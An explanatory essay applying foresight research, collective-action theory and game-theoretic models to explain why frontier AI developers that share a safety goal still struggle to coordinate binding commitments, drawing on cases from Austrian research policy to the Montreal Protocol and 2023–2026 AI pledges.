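# Why AI developers who share a safety goal still fail to coordinate their commitments

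## What a shared safety vision is, and what coordination adds to it

Coordination on AI safety means that rival AI companies together take precautions that each is reluctant to take alone. These companies are frontier developers, which train AI models at or near the highest current level of capability. The main American ones are OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and xAI. They all say they want advanced AI to be safe, and since 2023 they have signed several of the same pledges. But they also compete for customers, staff and investment, and a precaution such as longer testing delays a company while its rivals can keep moving. Two bodies of research bear on whether a shared goal can survive that pressure. Foresight research examines how people come to share a picture of the future, and the theory of collective action, from economics and political science, addresses why people who want the same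 result often fail to produce it.

### Foresight and the shared vision

Foresight is organised work in which stakeholders (people and organisations with an interest in an outcome and some power over it) examine possible futures together and often agree on one to aim for. Cuhls, Dönitz and colleagues (2024), in *Foresight*, trace its beginnings to operations research of the 1950s, above all to military work at the RAND Corporation, a research institute in California. Forecasters at the time mostly tried to predict a single future. From the 1960s on, other researchers treated the future as open and explored several possibilities. This change matters for rivals who want to act together, because they can agree on a future to aim for only if they think the future depends on their choices.

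The economist Attila Havas (2005), in *Terminology and Methodology for Benchmarking Foresight Programmes*, counts a programme as foresight only if it aims to influence decisions, considers alternative futures and is participatory. To be participatory, a programme must involve at least two different groups of stakeholders, circulate preliminary results to outsiders and ask them for comments, so a closed meeting between company heads and officials would not qualify.

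His glossary also distinguishes a vision from a scenario. A vision describes an end state without the path that leads to it, while a full scenario is a timeline of actions and events that ends in such a state. Someone who agrees to a vision has therefore not agreed to any particular step towards it. By extension, a shared vision is a future that several parties say they want, without yet saying who must do what.

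The Delphi survey, a questionnaire in two or more rounds, is a well-tried way to bring opinions together. In 1970, Japan's Science and Technology Agency asked several thousand experts from industry, universities and government when various innovations were likely to arrive, how important they would be and what might hold them back. It then sent the same experts a summary of the answers and let them confirm or change their own. Japan has repeated the exercise about every five years, according to Ben Martin's chapter in *International Practice in Technology Foresight* (UNIDO, 2002). The second round of such a survey can change what experts believe, but it doesn't commit their employers to anything.

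### The hope that agreement will lead to action

Advocates of foresight nonetheless expect a vision to change behaviour. In *Governing policy processes and foresight*, Havas (2011) argues that foresight can reduce uncertainty because participants who arrive at a shared vision can align their efforts, though he does not argue that they must. This is plausible, since much of what makes planning hard is not knowing what other organisations will do, and a company that knows where the others are heading can plan with more confidence. Havas adds that the major stakeholders must take part, meaning those who can shift a trend by setting the strategy of their own organisations. He also warns that foresight cannot solve any policy problem on its own.

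In their book *Research Foresight* (1989), Martin and John Irvine had set out the same hope in more detail, as five aims. The first is communication between groups that seldom meet. The second is concentration on the longer term, which means that people who spend their days on this year's problems have to look ten or twenty years ahead. The third is coordination, in which the groups adjust their plans to one another, and the fourth is consensus, or some agreement on which directions deserve priority. The fifth is commitment, the sense among people who helped shape the conclusions that they ought to carry them out.

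Commitment in that sense is a state of mind. Among AI companies, the word usually means a public statement that a party will take or refrain from specified actions, as it does here. A company can make such a statement with little conviction, and its staff can feel strongly about a goal even if the company has promised nothing on it.

Some of the five aims are easier to achieve than others. In his 2002 chapter, Martin gives the benefits of the process at least as much weight as the resulting priorities and policies. This is one of his two reasons why a country cannot simply buy Japan's results and act on them. But as examples of what the Netherlands, France and the United Kingdom were starting to gain, he lists better communication, new networks and longer time horizons. These are useful, but none obliges anyone to change a plan. The National Academy of Public Administration, an American body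 that advises on how to run government, similarly explains that people who build scenarios together come to recognise the same trends, which makes it easier to talk about strategy.

People who share a concern may still not talk to each other. *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides* (Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh, 2026) compared 3,555 research papers from two communities: AI safety, which mostly tries to anticipate risks from growing capabilities, and AI ethics, which has long studied injustice and harm that AI already causes. Both worry about transparency, reproducibility, and weak governance, yet 95.4 per cent of the papers were classed as disengaged from the other field. A language model did the scoring, and a paper on a narrow technical question need not discuss the other field, so the figure is better evidence that a shared concern produces little contact by itself than that the two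 fields are hostile to each other.

### Three ways to agree and still fail

Suppose two developers, A and B, share a safety vision and both sign a statement that powerful AI models should be safe before release. If A then announces that it will test every new model for eight weeks before release, it has made a commitment, which it can keep or break regardless of what B does. Coordination begins when the two adjust their actions to each other. Here, that means both test for eight weeks, starting with their next models, each can see that the other is doing so, and both understand what will happen if one stops.

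Coordinating is difficult because it is a collective action problem, in which everyone would gain if everyone acted, but each has a reason not to act. That reason varies, and game theorists, who study choices whose results depend on what others choose, use small payoff tables to distinguish the cases. In the games below, A and B choose at the same time, without knowing each other's choice. The first number in each cell is A's payoff and the second is B's. The numbers are illustrative and do not come from data on real companies.

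The prisoner's dilemma is named after two suspects who each gain by testifying against the other. For the developers, cooperating means doing the eight weeks of testing, and defecting means skipping it.

| | B cooperates | B defects |
|---|---|---|
| A cooperates | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| A defects | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

If B cooperates, A gets 3 by cooperating and 5 by defecting. If B defects, A gets 0 by cooperating and 1 by defecting. So A does better by defecting in either case. B faces the same payoffs, so both defect and get 1 each, even though both would prefer 3 each and know it. Talking more about the benefits of cooperation doesn't change the payoffs, but a penalty of more than 2 for defecting would make cooperation the better choice whatever the other side does.

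The stag hunt comes from a passage in Rousseau about hunters who can catch a stag only if everyone stays at his post, while any of them can leave and catch a hare alone. "Holding" means keeping the pledge, and "dropping" means abandoning it.

| | B holds | B drops |
|---|---|---|
| A holds | 4, 4 | 0, 3 |
| A drops | 3, 0 | 2, 2 |

A developer no longer gains by cheating when its rival holds, since it gets 4 by holding too and only 3 by dropping. It still risks holding alone, however. Let *p* be the probability, in A's judgement, that B will hold. Holding is then worth 4*p* on average, and dropping is worth 3*p* + 2(1 − *p*), or *p* + 2. Holding is better only when 4*p* is greater than *p* + 2, that is, when *p* is above two-thirds. Two developers who would both prefer to hold together, but who each put the other's reliability at 60 per cent, will therefore both drop, which will confirm their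 doubts about each other.

In a larger group, a developer needs more confidence in each of the others. Suppose six developers make a commitment. Each gets a payoff of 4 if all six keep it, but a developer that keeps it while another drops it gets 0. A developer that drops it gets 3 if the other five keep it and 2 otherwise. Keeping the commitment is then the better choice only if a developer puts the chance that *all* the others will keep it above two-thirds. If it thinks them equally reliable and their decisions independent, it needs about 92 per cent confidence in each one.

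Parties can also fail to reach an agreement even if each would keep any agreement it made. In a bargaining problem, all parties prefer some agreement to none but disagree about which one. For example, developers A and B might both want a common testing standard, but standard X suits A's products better and standard Y suits B's.

| | B insists on X | B insists on Y |
|---|---|---|
| A insists on X | 3, 2 | 0, 0 |
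| A insists on Y | 0, 0 | 2, 3 |

Both developers are better off with either standard than with none. But suppose B is asking for Y, and A must decide whether to accept it or hold out for X. Accepting is worth 2 to A. Holding out is worth 3 if B gives in and 0 if B does not, so it has the higher expected value if A thinks the chance that B will give in is above two-thirds. B can reason the same way about Y. If both are that optimistic, neither gives in and both get nothing.

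How much a shared vision helps depends on the game. It does almost nothing in the prisoner's dilemma, where the parties already agree on which outcome is better. In the bargaining problem, X and Y both satisfy the vision, so it cannot settle the choice between them. It could be decisive in the stag hunt, because good evidence that a rival wants the same outcome may raise *p* above the threshold. Havas's hope fits the stag hunt best, and so does his condition that the major stakeholders take part, since a single absentee can make the hunt fail.

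People who agree on the danger can therefore still disagree about which game the AI companies are playing. The answer depends largely on whether a company that breaks a pledge alone ends up better off than if every company had kept it (5 against 3) or worse off (3 against 4). This may well differ from one pledge to another.

### The companies and their pledges

OpenAI makes ChatGPT, and Anthropic, which former OpenAI employees founded, makes Claude. Google develops the Gemini models, Meta the Llama and Muse models, and Elon Musk's xAI the Grok models. Microsoft and Amazon also train models and sell computing power to other developers, while Nvidia designs most of the chips the industry uses. The American government meets with many of the same companies to discuss frontier models. *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren't happy* (Nolan, 2026) lists OpenAI, Anthropic,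 Google, Meta and Nvidia among the companies at a White House meeting in August 2026. China also has strong developers, such as DeepSeek, Alibaba and Zhipu AI, but they sign joint pledges less often.

Those pledges differ in form. Some are joint documents, beginning with the safeguards that President Biden's administration brokered and seven companies accepted in 2023, as Improve the News' *Leading tech firms agree to White House AI safeguards* reported. In Seoul a year later, companies promised to publish their own rules on which model capabilities call for which safeguards, now usually called frontier safety policies. The European Union's code of practice is a voluntary guide to duties under its AI Act, and companies that signed it were invited to join a task force on its implementation, according to Transformer's *Who really won the moratorium fight?*.

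In the summer and autumn of 2026, public statements addressed the pace of AI development. The Center for AI Safety's *AISN #78* covered an open letter calling for that pace to be controlled. In September, Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, argued for pacing in his essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*. Pacing means deliberately slowing the growth of AI capabilities, without necessarily stopping it, so that safety work can keep up. He also promised to admit embedded evaluators, who are independent assessors working inside a company with access similar to an employee's. Other chief executives endorsed the essay separately.

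| Pledge and date | Signatories or supporters | What they promised or called for |
|---|---|---|
| White House commitments, July 2023 | Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI | Make products safe before release; accept third-party oversight |
| Seoul commitments, May 2024 | Sixteen companies at first, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, xAI and Zhipu AI | Publish a frontier safety policy; do not develop or deploy a model whose risks the company cannot keep below its own limits |
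| EU code of practice, July 2025 | Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral, OpenAI and others; xAI for the safety chapter only | Document models, respect copyright, assess and reduce severe risks |
| Employee statement, July 2026 | Employees of AI companies | Control the pace of AI development |
| Endorsements of pacing, September 2026 | Dario Amodei (Anthropic), Sam Altman (OpenAI), Elon Musk (xAI) | Pace frontier development; Anthropic and OpenAI also promised embedded evaluators |
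| White House Accord, 29 September 2026 | Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI, xAI, with President Trump | Set up four layers of controls and audits; meet regularly on standards |

The White House Accord combines a vision, commitments and the beginnings of coordination in two pages. The vision is that frontier models operate safely and as intended. It appears under the heading "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities", reproduced in Yeni Şafak's *Trump signs 'Super Intelligence' safety accord with tech CEOs*. The commitments are the four layers listed in Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*. Each company is to monitor its models' capabilities and alignment (roughly, whether a model behaves as its makers intend) during training and deployment. An internal team checks that the monitoring works, an independent outside auditor or evaluator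 checks it again, and an independent board committee receives the reports and makes sure the company fixes any problems they uncover.

A company could do all of that by itself. Only the promise to meet regularly and establish standards and best practices requires the signatories to coordinate with one another. Business Standard's *US AI accord* points out that the Accord names no common auditor and no single method of testing. Until those meetings produce a standard, six companies can each use a different test to carry out the same commitment.

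## Why agreement on a goal does not produce a plan

A shared goal changes nothing until specific people take on the work. The parties have to word the goal, divide it into tasks, get their own organisations to approve those tasks, and find someone to pay for them. An agreement can break down at any of these steps, and the participants may be slow to notice because everyone still supports the goal.

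*Doing Things Collaboratively* (Huxham and Vangen, 2009) draws on the authors' 15 years of work as facilitators, consultants and trainers to alliances and partnerships. People set up partnerships so that organisations can achieve together what none could achieve alone, which Huxham and Vangen call collaborative advantage. They found that the result is very often collaborative inertia, in which a partnership produces almost nothing, produces results very slowly, or succeeds only after a good deal of pain. Their examples include charities, public agencies, joint ventures and supply chains.

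### Wording that nobody can reject

Organisations join a partnership for different reasons. Huxham and Vangen distinguish the aims of the partnership from those of each organisation and each individual. They add that partners state some aims openly, take others for granted and deliberately hide the rest. One participant said their company mostly wanted experience of doing business in China and cared little about the alliance's declared purpose. An open discussion might reveal such differences, but some could be impossible to reconcile. The manager of an urban regeneration partnership, writing a funding bid, therefore saw the task as stating the aims "so that none of the parties can disagree".

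Developers can agree on a pledge if its wording is vague enough that nobody can reject it, but such wording also rules nothing out. For example, developers A and B can both sign a pledge of "safety before release" in good faith. If A takes it to mean eight weeks of testing and B takes it to mean the tests it already runs, neither has a reason to change anything.

The design of foresight exercises tends to produce broad wording. *Prospective Voluntary Agreements to Escape Carbon Lock-in* (Könnölä, Unruh and Carrillo-Hermosilla, 2004) compares them with voluntary environmental agreements, in which companies promise to pollute less, usually as an alternative to regulation. A foresight exercise is meant for learning, so nobody in it makes a binding decision. Participants then have less reason to lobby or defend fixed positions, and even people with a history of conflict can work together. But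 the resulting vision and recommendations are so abstract that they are hard to act on.

Negotiation between industry and government has roughly the opposite strengths and weaknesses. It can produce commitments, but the negotiators usually limit the agenda to a few issues at the start, then argue over how to divide the gains and costs. Poorly defined targets are a problem here too, because they make it easier to free ride, or enjoy a benefit while leaving its cost to others. In Climate Wise, a voluntary programme of the US Environmental Protection Agency, most companies' targets could be met through better housekeeping, without radical changes in technology. A company can therefore keep its commitment while doing little more than it would have done anyway.

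### From words to tasks

*The tower of Babylon in the governance of research, technology and innovation* (Dinges, Biegelbauer and Wilhelmer, 2018) describes how Austria's political parties all wanted to raise spending on research and development to 3 per cent of national income. There was little disagreement about this goal, but there were fights over budgets, priorities and policy instruments, mostly between ministries.

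In 2011 the government published a research strategy, and nine working groups of civil servants set out to implement it. One group covered "quality of life and demographic change", but its five ministries could not agree on what either term meant or which should be the focus. Each ministry tended to interpret the terms according to its own responsibilities. Someone from the innovation ministry might think of technology that relieves the burden of ill health, someone from the economics ministry of a more competitive economy, and someone from the social ministry of affordable products for older people. The disagreement was probably about more than vocabulary, since the choice of definition would also affect which ministry's projects counted.

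In 2013 the Ministry for Transport, Innovation and Technology commissioned outside experts to help. Their team proposed treating quality of life as the objective and demographic change as something that would affect it, and narrowed the subject to how people get around. About forty people from industry, public transport, health services, research and non-governmental organisations then attended two forums several months apart. At the first, they imagined life in 2035 and performed five sketches, four utopian and one dystopian. At the second, they turned the results into research questions, discussed each question's objectives and who would be responsible for it, and tested the list against unlikely but disruptive events. The resulting proposals included research on affordable transport and on getting more people to walk and cycle.

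An organised process can take people from a vague aim to a list of tasks. It helped that the subject had become much narrower and that one ministry had paid for the work. Dinges and colleagues think that most likely nothing would have changed without that funding. They also think the year's work improved communication between the ministries, but they left open whether the results would be enough to coordinate the ministries' actions.

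### Delegates who cannot bind their organisations

Even a good list of tasks needs people with the authority to accept it. Huxham and Vangen (2000) found in *Ambiguity, complexity and dynamics in the membership of collaboration* that partners may not even know who the other partners are. In one youth project, the director named seven members of a working group. When the researchers interviewed all seven and asked each to name the others, nobody gave the full list, and some named people who were not on it. One man, whom the others considered a key member, insisted that he was a "resource" to the group rather than a member because the partnership's board had instructed him to attend.

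When it is this unclear who the members are, it is also unclear who has agreed to anything. Huxham and Vangen also found people who could not tell whether another participant was speaking for an employer, for some other group, or only for himself. A delegate who does speak for an employer has to answer to that employer afterwards, which makes it harder to compromise. But the partnership needs enough independence to do its work.

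Foresight exercises can widen this gap between the delegate and the organisation. Dinges and colleagues recommend a distant date such as 2035 because it frees participants from the obligations and constraints of their jobs. People who can forget their budgets for a day will find it easier to agree on a desirable future, but they then return to the same budgets and to superiors who did not attend.

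In Austria, those superiors had largely lost interest. Several ministers presented the research strategy at a press conference but then paid it no further attention. The two ministries responsible for the working group had no power over the others, and the civil servants could not ask anyone higher up to settle a dispute. Dinges and colleagues say this lack of political leadership was probably the strategy's biggest problem. Havas's condition that major stakeholders take part is therefore harder to meet than it sounds, because an organisation can send someone to every meeting without sending anyone who can change its plans.

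### The exercise ends before the costs begin

Participation takes time. In a master's thesis at the University of Turku, Halkilahti (2021) surveyed and interviewed seven graduates of a foresight training programme, each from a different organisation. Obstacles to taking part in foresight included lack of time, lack of shared aims for participating and the absence of a systematic process. These obstacles arose among people who worked for the same employer. Partnerships between organisations add to people's ordinary work and can multiply quickly. A manager at a careers guidance organisation told Huxham and Vangen that the organisation belonged to 56 partnerships.

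Long-term work also competes with urgent problems. Havas describes this in the emerging economies of Central and Eastern Europe, where budget deficits, unemployment and strained public services competed with long-term reforms for money, expertise and politicians' attention. He hopes a well-designed foresight process can help balance the two, though starting one takes some of the same scarce attention.

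Carrying out the recommendations in a final report is a larger burden than producing the report. Recommendations are sometimes carried out. The United Kingdom's first Technology Foresight Programme, in 1994 and 1995, relied on 15 panels for different sectors, and Könnölä and colleagues note that it led to several new programmes of joint research between universities and industry. But joint research offers its participants something, while a company that follows a recommendation to delay its own product has to give something up. A report that doesn't identify who will accept that loss leaves out the hardest part.

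Könnölä and colleagues proposed continuing the foresight process until it produces an agreement on who will do what, which they call a prospective voluntary agreement. Rounds of learning alternate with rounds of negotiation. A wide circle of stakeholders contributes ideas, while a smaller group of officials and industry representatives drafts the agreement. The authorities bring economic incentives and the threat of regulation, so refusing to negotiate has consequences. The proposal is conceptual and includes little on monitoring the agreement afterwards. Könnölä, Unruh and Carrillo-Hermosilla later looked for evidence in a Nordic foresight project on hydrogen energy (*Toward prospective voluntary agreements*, 2007). A single project can illustrate the method but cannot establish that it works better than ordinary foresight or negotiation.

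### What self-reports and case studies cannot show

Most research on foresight has the same weakness. Daheim (2023) reviewed research and innovation foresight for the European Commission in *R&I Foresight* and concluded that what is known about its effects comes from self-assessments and qualitative reviews rather than robust scientific evaluations. She cites a survey by the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development, covering 14 government exercises and 13 organisations, which reports that foresight influenced national plans and research funding. The survey's evidence is qualitative and mostly public.

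The people who supply the evidence often have a stake in it. Dinges and colleagues assess the work of a team they belonged to. Halkilahti's informants had trained in foresight, so they had reason to want their organisations to spend more time on it. Huxham and Vangen collected much of their material while helping partnerships with real problems, and a partnership in difficulty may be more likely to call in a facilitator. Huxham's overview of their theory, *Theorising collaboration practice* (2003), explains that its themes are mostly issues that practitioners regard as sources of pain or reward. The theory is therefore a good guide to what people find difficult, but it does not give a failure rate.

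None of these studies compares failed partnerships with similar ones that succeeded. If members of eight out of ten failed partnerships complain of too little time, and so do members of eight out of ten successful ones, then lack of time does not explain the failures. Members may also say they had no time because it blames nobody and is less awkward than telling an interviewer that their employer did not want the partnership.

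These studies can still show how a partnership can fail, since one well-documented case is enough for that. They cannot rank the barriers or show how often each is decisive. Austrian ministries also differ greatly from AI companies. Ministries compete for budgets and influence, but they don't lose customers to one another. However, frontier developers may find it easier to define a task than the five ministries did, because there are few of them and their engineers share a technical vocabulary.

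### The case for leaving things vague

The American legal scholar Cass Sunstein defended vague agreement in *Incompletely Theorized Agreements* (1995), arguing that people can often agree on what to do without agreeing on why. One person may want to protect an endangered species because nature has value in itself, and another because the species might yield a medicine, but both can support the same law. Such agreements save time and let people with deep disagreements live under common rules.

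Charlotte Stix and Matthijs Maas (2021) applied the idea to AI policy in *Bridging the gap*, which addresses the division between AI ethics and AI safety. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh later found little contact between the two fields. Stix and Maas proposed that the two sides work together on selected policies that both have reason to want, while keeping their separate views. For example, someone worried about discrimination and someone worried about loss of control might both support outside audits.

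Huxham and Vangen give similar advice, drawn from practice. They write that often the only practical way forward is to start some action before the partners have fully agreed on their aims. If the first step is modest and succeeds, it builds some trust, and the partners can then try something more ambitious. They accept that this gradual approach does not suit a group that must reach a major objective immediately. This exception is important for AI if capabilities are advancing as fast as many developers believe.

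In all these examples, the parties settle on a definite action and leave their reasons or final aims open, whereas companies with a typical safety vision agree that models should be safe but not on what to do. Sunstein recognised that agreement on a broad principle can also be useful. People may accept a constitutional guarantee of equality, for instance, while disagreeing about what it requires in particular cases. Courts can usually decide those cases later, but AI companies that sign a broad pledge have no comparable body, so each interprets its own promise.

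### One request and many remedies

In July 2026, employees of frontier AI companies published *Pacing the Frontier*, a short statement that combines a broad vision with one specific request. It says that AI could bring a dramatically better future, but that companies may be close to automating AI research, and capabilities might then grow faster than people's ability to understand or control them. It also says that society may need the option to buy time, but that every company and country is under pressure not to slow down alone. The signatories therefore asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the technical and governance tools needed to pace automated AI development deliberately.

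The number of people who signed the statement grew from just over 1,000 to more than 1,200, the latter figure coming from The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research*. Signatories included the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI, several of Anthropic's founders, and senior staff at Google. Two non-profits, Guidelight AI Standards and Encode AI, helped organise the statement.

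As The Decoder points out, the signatories did not call for a stop or a pause. They wanted the ability to slow down if it became necessary, which someone can support while doubting that it ever will. Their personal comments show how much disagreement this left room for:

| Signatory | View of the remedy |
|---|---|
| Leo Gao, OpenAI | The companies must coordinate to slow the race |
| Danny Sawyer, Google | Deliberate pacing is extremely difficult and might do more harm than good, but planning is better than reacting in a panic |
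| Joshua Achiam, OpenAI | He does not know what form the tools should take, and hopes that governance will not become sprawling or excessive |
| John Schulman, Thinking Machines | The companies should start designing the mechanisms voluntarily, before the government gets involved |

The comments accompanying the statement show that people signed the same request while disagreeing about whether pacing would help, who should design it and how far it should go. They cannot show how common each view was, because there were only 76 comments when the statement had 1,171 signatories, and people with unusual views may have been more eager to explain themselves.

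The signatories agreed on a next step for different reasons, which is close to what Sunstein had in mind. Schulman valued the signatures partly because they help create common knowledge. Each signatory can see that the others recognise a possible need to coordinate, and knows that the others can see this too. The request also postpones the argument about slowing down until there is some way to do it.

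The argument may resume before then, however, because whoever builds the tools will have to decide what they are for. Measuring the computing power used to train a model would help enforce a limit on computing power, but a limit on how much AI research a company may automate would need different measurements, probably from inside the company. An engineer who wants to slow AI development and one who wants only a way to halt it in an emergency could disagree from the start about which tools to build.

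The signatories addressed their request to the US government, and they could make it without committing their employers to any delay. Those who commented did so in a personal capacity. The list gives many signatories' job titles, and a title such as chief scientist lends weight to a signature but does not make it a company decision. A chief scientist can argue for a delay, refuse to work on a model or resign, but the chief executive and board ultimately decide whether the company delays a release or signs an agreement with its rivals.

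Of the twenty people at the top of the list, only Dario Amodei ran a frontier developer. He could commit Anthropic, and in September he did, by promising to admit embedded evaluators. That was a separate decision about a specific measure that Anthropic could take on its own. His signature in July had not obliged him to make that promise, nor did it oblige the other signatories' companies to do anything.

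## Costs that fall on the participants while the benefits are shared

When a developer spends heavily to stop thieves from copying a dangerous model, everyone is safer, including its rivals, but only the developer pays. Economists call this kind of benefit a public good because people receive it whether or not they paid for it, and one person's enjoyment of it leaves no less for others. *Examining AI Safety as a Global Public Good* (Blomquist, Siegel and colleagues, 2025) argues that markets may supply too little AI safety because each company can free ride on what the others spend.

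### Olson's argument

In *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965), the American economist Mancur Olson disputed the assumption, once held by many political thinkers, that people with a common interest would tend to organise to pursue it. Unless a group is quite small, or can use coercion or some other special device, he wrote, "rational, self-interested individuals will not act to achieve their common or group interests". According to Elinor Ostrom, a political scientist who studied how communities manage shared resources, this claim soon became known as the zero contribution thesis.

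Group size affects how much of the benefit returns to the member who pays. A lobbying campaign might cost 100 and bring an industry 1,000. If the industry has five equal firms, each receives 200, so any one of them would gain by paying for the whole campaign. If it has fifty, each receives 20, and no firm will pay for the campaign alone. Members of a small group are also more likely to notice when one of them stops contributing.

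This arithmetic assumes that the members divide a fixed benefit between them. A safer world is a pure public good, so an extra member does not reduce the benefit to the others. A larger group also has more money and more potential contributors. Size is therefore a weaker obstacle when the benefit is a pure public good than when it must be divided.

Unequal stakes can make it easier to provide a shared benefit. If one of the fifty firms stands to receive 300 of the 1,000, it will pay for the campaign itself, and the other forty-nine will benefit without paying. Olson called a group with such a member "privileged" and observed that the small members tend to exploit the large one. Blomquist and colleagues apply the idea to states. They suggest that a great power might set and enforce AI safety standards mainly for its own purposes and still make other countries safer, but warn that acting alone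 could also intensify a race between powers.

Olson's "special device" is usually a selective incentive, meaning a reward or penalty that depends on whether a member has contributed. For example, a professional association can attract members by offering cheap insurance only to them, then use their fees to pay for lobbying that benefits the whole profession.

How small a group must be to succeed depends on what its members are trying to provide, and Olson did not prove a threshold. Having only a handful of frontier developers may therefore not be enough for them to coordinate.

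### Six firms and one safeguard

Suppose six firms are each deciding whether to adopt a safeguard that costs the adopter 1 and gives every firm, including the adopter, a benefit of 0.3. Adopting it leaves a firm 0.7 worse off than not adopting it, whatever the others do. Yet if all six adopted it, each would receive 1.8 at a cost of 1, a gain of 0.8, so the firms face a six-player prisoner's dilemma.

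| Firms that adopt | Gain to each adopter | Gain to each other firm | Total gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | −0.7 | 0.3 | 0.8 |
| 2 | −0.4 | 0.6 | 1.6 |
| 3 | −0.1 | 0.9 | 2.4 |
| 4 | 0.2 | 1.2 | 3.2 |
| 5 | 0.5 | 1.5 | 4.0 |
| 6 | 0.8 | – | 4.8 |

An agreement can improve on zero, but by less than one might hope. *A Theory of International Cooperation*, by the economist Scott Barrett (1998), models treaties between countries, and the model also works for these firms. In the simple version, each party first decides whether to join. The members then decide together whether all of them will adopt the safeguard, choosing whatever is best for them as a group. Finally, the parties outside the agreement make their own choices.

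The outsiders never adopt the safeguard, since each would lose 0.7 by doing so. The members adopt it only if there are at least four of them, because three adopters would each lose 0.1 while four would each gain 0.2. If one of four members leaves, the other three drop the safeguard and the firm that left gets 0 instead of 0.2, so none of the four has a reason to leave.

Nobody has a reason to join either. The two outsiders already gain 1.2 each, and one that became the fifth member would see its gain fall to 0.5. An agreement among all six also fails. If one firm leaves, the other five still do better by continuing than by stopping, so the gain of the firm that left rises from 0.8 to 1.5. The stable number of members is the smallest whole number above the cost divided by the benefit. Here that ratio is 1 ÷ 0.3, or about 3.3, so the stable number is four.

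Each outsider gains six times as much as each member, so every firm would like four of the others to form the agreement. Barrett compares the decision to join with the game of chicken, in which two drivers head towards each other and each hopes the other will swerve. If all the firms choose at once, the model doesn't determine which four join, but if they choose one after another, the first two stay out and the last four have to join. A firm can therefore gain by announcing early and believably that it will stay out.

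The six could try to prevent this with a tougher rule, under which everyone abandons the safeguard if anyone leaves. A firm would then get 0.8 by staying and 0 by leaving, so it would stay. But if a firm left anyway, the other five would each get 0 by carrying out the threat and 0.5 by ignoring it, so they would have good reason to renegotiate and keep the safeguard. A firm that foresees this can leave without fearing the threat. Barrett requires agreements to survive such renegotiation, and this requirement keeps membership down.

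Repeating the game doesn't remove the limit. Barrett also analysed a version in which the parties choose repeatedly and punish a cheat by withholding their own cooperation for a time, which hurts the punishers as well as the cheat. With the numbers above, a group of four can sustain full cooperation this way, but a group of five or six cannot.

### Why agreements achieve least when the gains are largest

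Barrett had already developed the argument in *Self-Enforcing International Environmental Agreements* (1994). No outside authority can enforce a treaty, so it has to be self-enforcing, meaning that no member gains by leaving and no outsider gains by joining. Barrett found that such treaties can achieve little when many countries share a resource and would gain a great deal from full cooperation.

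A chapter published by the FAO, the United Nations' food and agriculture agency, models ten identical countries that each choose how much pollution to prevent. Their combined net benefits are 38,000 if they act separately and 200,000 if they cooperate fully. The stable treaty has only three members and raises the total to 57,200, achieving about 12 per cent of the possible improvement. Countries have an automatic incentive to join and stay, because the members prevent more pollution when a country joins and less when one leaves. But in a large group, one departure makes little difference to the others, so they have little reason to respond strongly.

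The following table shows how the value of a safeguard affects the result for the six firms. Adopting the safeguard always costs 1, and only the benefit to each firm varies.

| Benefit to each firm from one adoption | Stable members | Total gain if all six adopt | Total gain from the stable agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.18 | 6 | 0.48 | 0.48 |
| 0.3 | 4 | 4.8 | 3.2 |
| 0.6 | 2 | 15.6 | 5.2 |

When the benefit is 0.18, the safeguard is barely worth having. Adopters gain only if all six firms adopt it, so nobody leaves, because a single departure would end the agreement. When the benefit is 0.6, two firms will continue without the others, and the other four can rely on them to do so. The more valuable safeguard still produces the larger total, 5.2 against 0.48, but that is only a third of what full cooperation would produce. The shortfall is 10.4, compared with zero when the benefit is 0.18.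 "Achieve least" in Barrett's finding is best understood as relative to what full cooperation would achieve.

These results depend on the strong assumptions that all parties are identical, that they can see one another's actions, and that members keep their promises. Barrett assumes compliance deliberately, to show that free riding can defeat an agreement even if nobody cheats on it. The simple model also leaves out payments between parties and links to trade or other issues. Different assumptions about costs and benefits give very different results, and the FAO chapter lists cases ranging from no countries signing to all of them signing.

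The model also assumes that every adoption contributes the same benefit. This is reasonable for safety research that others can copy, since each additional result is useful, but much less so if one careless developer could cause a disaster that cancels everyone else's precautions. Suppose each of the six firms received the 1.8 only if all of them adopted the safeguard. A firm that left would lose its net gain of 0.8, so the full agreement would be stable. The firms would then face a stag hunt, in which each needs enough confidence that the others will adopt the safeguard.

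Barrett himself warned against applying a theory of treaties to companies without adjustment. Where the law allows companies to cooperate, they can sign a contract that a court will enforce, so their agreement does not have to be self-enforcing. Where the law forbids cooperation, they may be unable to negotiate openly, and it is less plausible that they would choose what is best for the group. AI companies' joint pledges have mostly been voluntary statements without such a contract, so the companies are closer to the countries in Barrett's theory than to parties in an ordinary business deal.

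### How the Montreal Protocol made staying out expensive

Some agreements do attract almost every country. In the Montreal Protocol of 1987, countries agreed to restrict chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) and other chemicals that damage the ozone layer, which shields the Earth from ultraviolet radiation. According to an OECD report, these chemicals do the same damage wherever a country releases them. Each country would benefit from restrictions elsewhere even if it imposed none itself. Yet 163 countries had ratified the treaty by the time of that report.

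Part of the explanation is Article 4 of the 1987 Montreal Protocol, which controls trade with countries outside the treaty. The Centre for Public Impact's *The Montreal Protocol* says the restrictions were meant to keep CFC factories from moving to those countries. The restrictions also reduced the advantage of staying out, because a country that refused to join lost access to the members' CFC market.

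The participation rule also mattered. The treaty could take effect only after countries responsible for at least two-thirds of the world's estimated consumption in 1986 had ratified it, so a country that ratified early would not have to meet its obligations while most of the market was uncommitted. Once the treaty took effect, countries outside it faced trade restrictions from a large bloc.

The six firms show how the two provisions reinforce each other. Suppose each member of the agreement refuses business worth 0.2 to each outsider, at no cost to itself. An outsider saves 0.7 by not adopting the safeguard, so it would stay out if there were three members, when it would lose 0.6, but join if there were four, when it would lose 0.8. If the agreement takes effect only once four firms have signed, the penalty is large enough from the start to make the fifth firm join, and then the sixth. None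 of the six then gains by leaving.

Members must also be willing to impose such a penalty. A country that has stopped producing CFCs has its own reason to refuse imports, since foreign factories would otherwise take over the business and the damage would continue. Its threat to refuse imports is therefore more believable than a threat to resume polluting. Barrett credits trade sanctions with deterring free riding under the Montreal Protocol, and contrasts that treaty with the Kyoto Protocol on climate change, which had no comparable mechanism.

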